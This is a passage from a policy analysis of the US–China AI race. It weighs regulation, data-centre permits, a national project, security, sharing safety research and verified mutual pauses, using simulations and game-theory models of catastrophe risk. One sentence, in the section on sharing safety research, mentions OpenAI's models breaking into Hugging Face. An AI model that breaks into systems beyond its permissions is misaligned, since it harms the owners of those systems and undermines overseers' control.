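The advice to slow down voluntarily doesn't account for the pressure that the employees described in their letter. In Gan's model of three companies, a company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common limit would. A law that covers every American company removes that problem within the country, but not between countries. Liability deters companies by making them pay for the harm they cause, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and there might be nobody left to sue. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting regulation in addition to liability.

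Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf shares the suspicion and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But he thinks unrestrained competition is likely to produce the worst outcomes, so he objects to companies policing themselves, not to regulation. Whether the charge holds also depends on what the rules require. Rich companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, which fits the charge. But a wait that applies only to significantly more capable models would mostly hold back the leading company, and in November that was hardly in Anthropic's commercial interest.

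Anthropic's strategy has its own trade-off between speed and lead. Amodei says a leading company can do more to pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the trade-off is a bad one, because Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate and its progress makes others race.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. The politics may be harder to change. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that a consensus on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year.

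### Domestic rules with a rival still racing

Gan used the takeoff model described earlier to simulate what happens when the leader regulates itself and a follower six months behind keeps racing. A few of the results appeared earlier, but the table also shows which country causes the catastrophe. The middle columns assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, and the last column assumes that each country stays dangerous until it finishes. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

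| Rule for the leader | Chance of catastrophe | Leader causes it | Follower causes it | Chance if both stay dangerous until they finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of compute on safety, research unchanged | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
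| 0.85% on research, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moves to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

When the leader has no rival, the risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing, the ceiling makes a catastrophe more likely overall.

Timing explains the reversal. At full speed, the leader covers the second half of the capability range in about three months, and three quarters of its danger comes in that period. A ceiling on monthly risk lets the leader move quickly through the safer early stages, then slows it sharply once its systems become dangerous. The follower keeps advancing because it has more to copy and its own research speeds up as its models improve. Gan also assumes that it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Both countries therefore run very dangerous systems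 at the same time for much longer than they would in a race. Gan's figures imply that the follower's own chance of causing a catastrophe before the leader finishes rises from 20% to about 90%.

A fixed 5% research share slows the leader from the beginning. By Gan's equations, the leader finishes in about 33 months instead of 18, but it spreads the extra time across all levels of capability and spends a quarter of its compute on safety throughout. The 12-month pause comes at the start, before the follower has built a system that Gan counts as dangerous. After the pause, the leader uses its stockpiled compute to regain speed before the most dangerous stage.

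Amodei's proposed wait resembles the rule that makes researchers use older models, which raises the global risk to 87% in the simulation. Both restrict AI's help with research, which slows development most when AI does most of that research. This similarity is a reason to worry about the wait, but the simulation doesn't test his whole plan. He would also require risk assessments and evaluators, tighten export controls and let the government block dangerous training. A wait could reduce risk if companies used it to find and fix faults in each new model, but Gan's version of the rule doesn't include that work.

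The rule that moves compute from customers to safety is unusual because it leaves both countries' dates, and therefore the lead, unchanged. It lowers the risk to 57%, so neither side of this dispute has a reason to oppose it, although customers and shareholders would. To reach that risk with research limits alone, keeping safety at its usual 5% of compute, the leader would have to cut its research share to 2.5% and finish about 20 months late.

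The ranking changes if the follower stays dangerous after the leader finishes. The pause then helps much less, and the safety requirement without a slowdown achieves almost nothing. The best rule in the table becomes the slowest one that still keeps the leader in front, at 67%. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy and more time to learn about safety. But its lead is almost zero, so it would have no time to respond if something went wrong.

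Sharing safety knowledge could help more than further delay in that case. With 7.7% of the leader's compute on research and 25% on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. That chance would fall to 51% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 35% if the follower kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. Without any slowdown, the same sharing would leave the risk at 94%, so the follower needs both the knowledge and the time to use it.

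These percentages all depend on inputs that Gan assumed or took from the AI Futures Project's example. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best one-sided pause starts in month 15 rather than immediately, and it leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. The simulations are good evidence that a rule can reduce risk at home while raising it worldwide, but poor evidence about how likely that is or which real law would do it.

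### Would China slow down too?

An American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because American advances spread there, and Beijing might also copy the rule. Alexander notes that China has its own debate over whether it can put safety first without losing to America. If America took safety seriously, Chinese officials who want to do the same might have more room to act.

Suppose an American rule delays the frontier by two months, and there is a 30% chance that China adopts an equally strict one. On average, China slows by 0.6 months, the American lead shrinks by 1.4 months, and the break-even rate rises from 1 to 1.43. If diffusion also passed half of the American delay on to China whenever China didn't copy the rule, the rate would be 2.9.

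China might also respond to an American slowdown by speeding up. Krishnan warns that its government can redirect huge amounts of money very quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity, and that its apparent lack of interest in superintelligence may not last. If we add a 10% chance that China arrives two months sooner as a result, the break-even rate without diffusion falls from 1.43 to 1.25. China seems more likely to copy an American slowdown if officials present it as an invitation to do so and state a condition for ending it than if it looks like a domestic accident.

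China also regulates AI for its own reasons. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for many services that companies offer to the public. They exempt models not offered to the public in China. Like an American test before release, they can delay a product without delaying the research behind it, so they probably slow China's frontier development much less than its chatbot releases. If so, a stricter Chinese AI law would have to cover training and internal use to slow frontier development, and American proposals have only just begun to cover those. Beijing's reluctance to let in American chips may burden Chinese developers more than any of its safety rules.

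## Which other policies change sign, and which do not?

A rule that slows only American companies has a break-even rate of 1. A policy that speeds up only American companies, such as faster permits for data centres, has the same break-even rate, but those who support the rule would oppose the policy, and vice versa.

### Power for data centres

AI companies need buildings and electricity to use their chips. Suppose faster permits gave American developers 10% more compute. In the earlier example, America would otherwise arrive in month 24 and China in month 33, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The extra compute would bring America's date forward by about 1.1 months and lengthen its lead by the same amount. If half of this gain also reached China through diffusion, the break-even rate would rise from 1 to 2.

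The true gain may be smaller, because chips were scarce in 2026 too. A new power line doesn't help a company that can already power every chip it can buy. A permit might also move a data centre from an allied country to Texas, which would change neither date.

America also isn't well placed to win a building race. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) think it is unlikely to beat China at expanding its energy supply, although the Biden and Trump administrations both removed obstacles. They expect that Beijing could push towards a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than America if it came to see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule.

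China could cancel America's gain in lead by adding about 7% to its own compute. If America starts with 11 times as much compute as China, that increase would be about a fifteenth the size of America's. Both blocs would then arrive 1.1 months sooner with the same gap between them, which is bad at every $r$. China would need chips to do this, so the case for faster American permits depends partly on chip controls.

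### One national project

In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). A single project could pool the compute now split among American companies. If three equal companies pooled theirs, the square-root rule implies that the project would work 73% faster than any of them did alone. Bureaucracy would have to cut the project's productivity by more than 42% to make it slower than one company.

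Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers both effects and calls the overall result very unclear. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might outweigh the benefit of pooling compute, and one commenter on the note expected centralisation to slow progress massively. China might also centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently. The table shows how much the result depends on these guesses, with all shifts in months.

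| What happens | America's date | China's date | Lead | When the project is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project is 20% faster, and China carries on as before | −4 | 0 | +4 | if $r$ is above 1 |
| The project is 20% faster, and its secrecy delays China | −4 | +2 | +6 | if $r$ is above 0.67 |
| The project is 20% faster, and China centralises and also becomes 20% faster | −4 | −5.5 | −1.5 | never |
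| Bureaucracy makes the project 10% slower | +2.7 | 0 | −2.7 | if $r$ is below 1 |

In the third row, China gains more months than America because it has further to go. A Chinese speed-up of just 14% would cancel the gain in lead.

A single project would also end the race between American companies, which in the earlier example held the leader's safety level to about 8% instead of 25%. But Forethought points out that teams inside a project can race each other too, and that regulation could restrain separate companies. A government that set up the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment.

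Katzke and Futerman accept, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue from these premises that a national project would be extremely dangerous. China can keep pace if it can spy on the project, and otherwise has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. A single large site is also easier to destroy than several. Very strict security might put off the researchers the project needs. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

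There is little evidence that a country that fell behind would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which such countries regularly resorted to military force, but the players weren't risking real cities.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good because a small group could then seize power more easily. The project would be closely tied to the president, and no competitor would be able to spot abuses. This risk is separate from both total speed and relative lead.

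### Protecting weights and secrets

Better security gives China less to copy and takes up some of American researchers' time. It therefore delays both blocs, and China by more.

In the earlier case, China is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress through diffusion. If stronger security cuts diffusion by a quarter and slows American research by 2%, an American arrival due in month 24 slips by about two weeks, and the lead grows from six months to about 7.8 after two years. With these numbers, stronger security is good at every positive $r$.

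The result holds even if security slows research much more. In Gan's simple model, security this effective lengthens the lead in the long run unless it slows American researchers by half. If diffusion supplies only half of China's progress, that limit falls to a fifth. Some measures, such as cutting research computers off from the internet, would slow research by far more than 2%. A 2024 proposal for tighter security would use export law to make companies get licences before sharing controlled AI technology with employees from countries of concern, which could remove many good researchers from frontier work.

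It is less clear whether security can cut diffusion by a quarter. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union, and securing a model's weights doesn't stop others from distilling it.

Better security could also weaken the case for slowing American companies. If it cut the share of an American delay that passes to China from 80% to 40%, the break-even rate for slowing those companies would fall from 5 to about 1.7. People who want delay may therefore find it harder to win support for regulation once American secrets are safe.

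### Sharing safety research

Secrecy is less attractive for research that makes AI safer. If America shares a method whose only effect is to make Chinese systems less dangerous, neither country's AI timeline changes and everyone benefits.

Gan's simulations again show a large benefit if each country stays dangerous until it finishes. After a 12-month American pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 94% to 62% if China learns about safety as fast as America does at full speed, and to 47% if it adopts half of America's safety progress.

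*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends that both countries publish their research on alignment and control. The think tank says the U.S. could benefit even if China publishes nothing, because Chinese developers could build American methods into their open-weight models. It argues that better alignment isn't a long-term competitive advantage.

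Brundage and Werner also favour cooperation, but more cautiously, because they consider safety and capability too intertwined for governments to share everything about one and compete on the other. That seems right, since a method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them better research assistants.

Suppose sharing a method brings China's date forward by a month and leaves America's unchanged. Clara, who puts the chance of losing control at 5%, values a month of lead at 0.86 points, so the method would have to lower that chance by about 0.9 percentage points to be worth sharing. Dev, who puts the chance at 75%, would need a reduction of only about 0.2 percentage points. Some safety knowledge should easily meet both thresholds. For example, the Center for American Progress suggests a technical briefing for Chinese officials on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging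 Face. The officials would learn a lot about the danger but little about how to build a better model.

### Would either country want a limit?

A limit that binds both blocs avoids the usual objection to slowing down, but each government has to prefer it to racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could be enough to make them prefer it. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause, and winning the race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The result depends mainly on $C$, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

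According to the paper's formulas, when technological uncertainty is low and the two countries are level, a mutual pause is stable if $C$ is above about 1.6. But a mutual race is also stable until $C$ reaches about 8.9, because a country that pauses alone will probably lose. Between those values, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose a large lead would give the leader an 88% chance of winning if both sides paused. The leader is then willing to pause if the follower does, but the follower joins only if $C$ is above about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. If $C$ is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. A longer American lead could therefore make Washington more eager for a limit and Beijing less eager.

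The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cites open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute without being close to ready to stop.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think a country that races alone and wins still does worse than if both had held back. They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will.

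### How long could an agreement last?

Gan is less optimistic and assumes that each country would gain by cheating while the other paused. In the worked example, a country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If it secretly advances while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each country gets 1.5 points more from a mutual pause than from a race, with 0.9 due to a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 due to lower development costs.

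For an agreement to hold, cheating mustn't pay. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. With a probability $q$ of getting caught, cheating is worth

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 3.2.$$

Cheating has a lower expected payoff than the 2.5 points for complying once $q$, the chance that inspectors uncover it within the follower's catch-up time, exceeds 32%. If inspectors uncover cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month and the catch-up time is $w$ months, then $q = 1-e^{-mw}$. Deterrence therefore requires $m$ to be at least $0.383/w$, so halving the catch-up time doubles the detection rate needed.

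Each country must also lose no more from the monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains from the agreement. Gan sets this loss at $27m$ points, so the catch-up time must be at least 6.9 months.

It doesn't stay that long. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can close the same capability gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
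|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 points |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 points |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 points |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 points |

The cost passes 1.5 points in month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race than accept it. The next table shows how changing one condition shifts that date.

| Change | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
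| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs halve | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs double | the agreement never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | the agreement never starts |

The model applies only until 31.8 months into the planned 36-month pause. After that, a cheater would have too little time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

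Compute growth gives people who want a later agreement another reason to oppose faster permits for data centres. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the agreement wouldn't expire for this reason. Governments could grant fast permits only to data centres designed for inspection, which might make monitoring cheaper.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2 points per country.

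Greater danger can weaken the agreement. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulations, a leader that caught China cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race. Its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous, so the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan also counts it as a decisive loss when a cheating follower passes the paused leader. But in the simulation, even a leader that waits out the full 36 months finishes first, in month 39.6. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. A temporary lead would still matter if the follower could use its new systems as weapons before the leader finishes.

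An agreement helps because it allows a longer pause than a country could safely take alone. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, barely better than the 29% from an American pause of the same length. A 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 7%, and a 36-month one to 2.3%. But if each country stays dangerous until it finishes, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is still 79%.

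*Plan A*, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan uses as a test, would have America and China pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. This five-year pause is far longer than any agreement in the table, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new compute.

A mutual pause may also shrink the lead, because compute keeps growing during it. The capability gap stays the same, but both countries progress faster when they restart, so the follower covers the gap in less time. Suppose the follower does all its own research and is six months behind. By Gan's equations, a 24-month pause delays the first arrival by 12.5 months and cuts the lead to about 3.2 months. The break-even rate is 4.4, so someone who values a month of lead more than 4.4 months of delay should oppose the pause. Limiting the compute that each country may use for research after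 the pause could preserve the lead and double the delay.

### The talks so far

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a trust dilemma, his objection is a reason to find out whether China would pause if America did.

In a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks, China's state broadcaster asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from competition and to prove that any rules would bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress thought American law already largely met the second condition. The Center also suggested five results for the talks, including an emergency line for AI safety and a shared definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing down.

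*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. They then agreed to meet again by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

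At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's major achievements, but neither side had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

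An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. It does little to deter cheating, because a country secretly training a stronger model wouldn't report it. Verifying a limit requires inspectors or monitoring equipment in data centres, and none of these announcements provides for either.

### The policies compared

The table assumes that America is ahead. The last column rates the evidence about timing, which is often weaker than the evidence that a policy matters at all.

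| Policy | First arrival | American lead | Does it change sign? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America recruits researchers from China | sooner | longer | yes, usually at an $r$ below 1 | good on where researchers go, weak on how much they speed up AI |
| Chip export controls | slightly sooner if factories are full, otherwise about the same | longer | only if factories are full, and then at a low $r$ | good on compute, weak on how China adapts |
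| Open-weight releases | uncertain, because lost sales slow companies and competition hurries them | shorter if America publishes its best model, uncertain if China publishes | sometimes | fair on the gap between models, weak on how companies respond |
| Regulation at home | later, by days for disclosure rules and months for limits on pace | usually shorter, but less so if China copies America | yes, at an $r$ of 1 or more | rough estimates of the delay, little on China's response |
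| Faster permits and power for data centres | sooner if power is the bottleneck | longer unless China builds more too | yes, at an $r$ of 1 or more | weak |
| A single national project | probably sooner, but bureaucracy could delay it | uncertain | yes, in most cases | very weak, mostly argument |
| Protecting weights and secrets | slightly later | longer | no, unless security is extremely burdensome | fair on the direction, weak on the size |
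| Sharing safety research with China | about the same | the same, or shorter if it also helps capability | no, unless it speeds up AI | weak, mostly simulations |
| Verified limits on both blocs | later | the same capability gap, but perhaps fewer months | only if stockpiled compute shortens the lead | models with invented payoffs, and no agreement to study |
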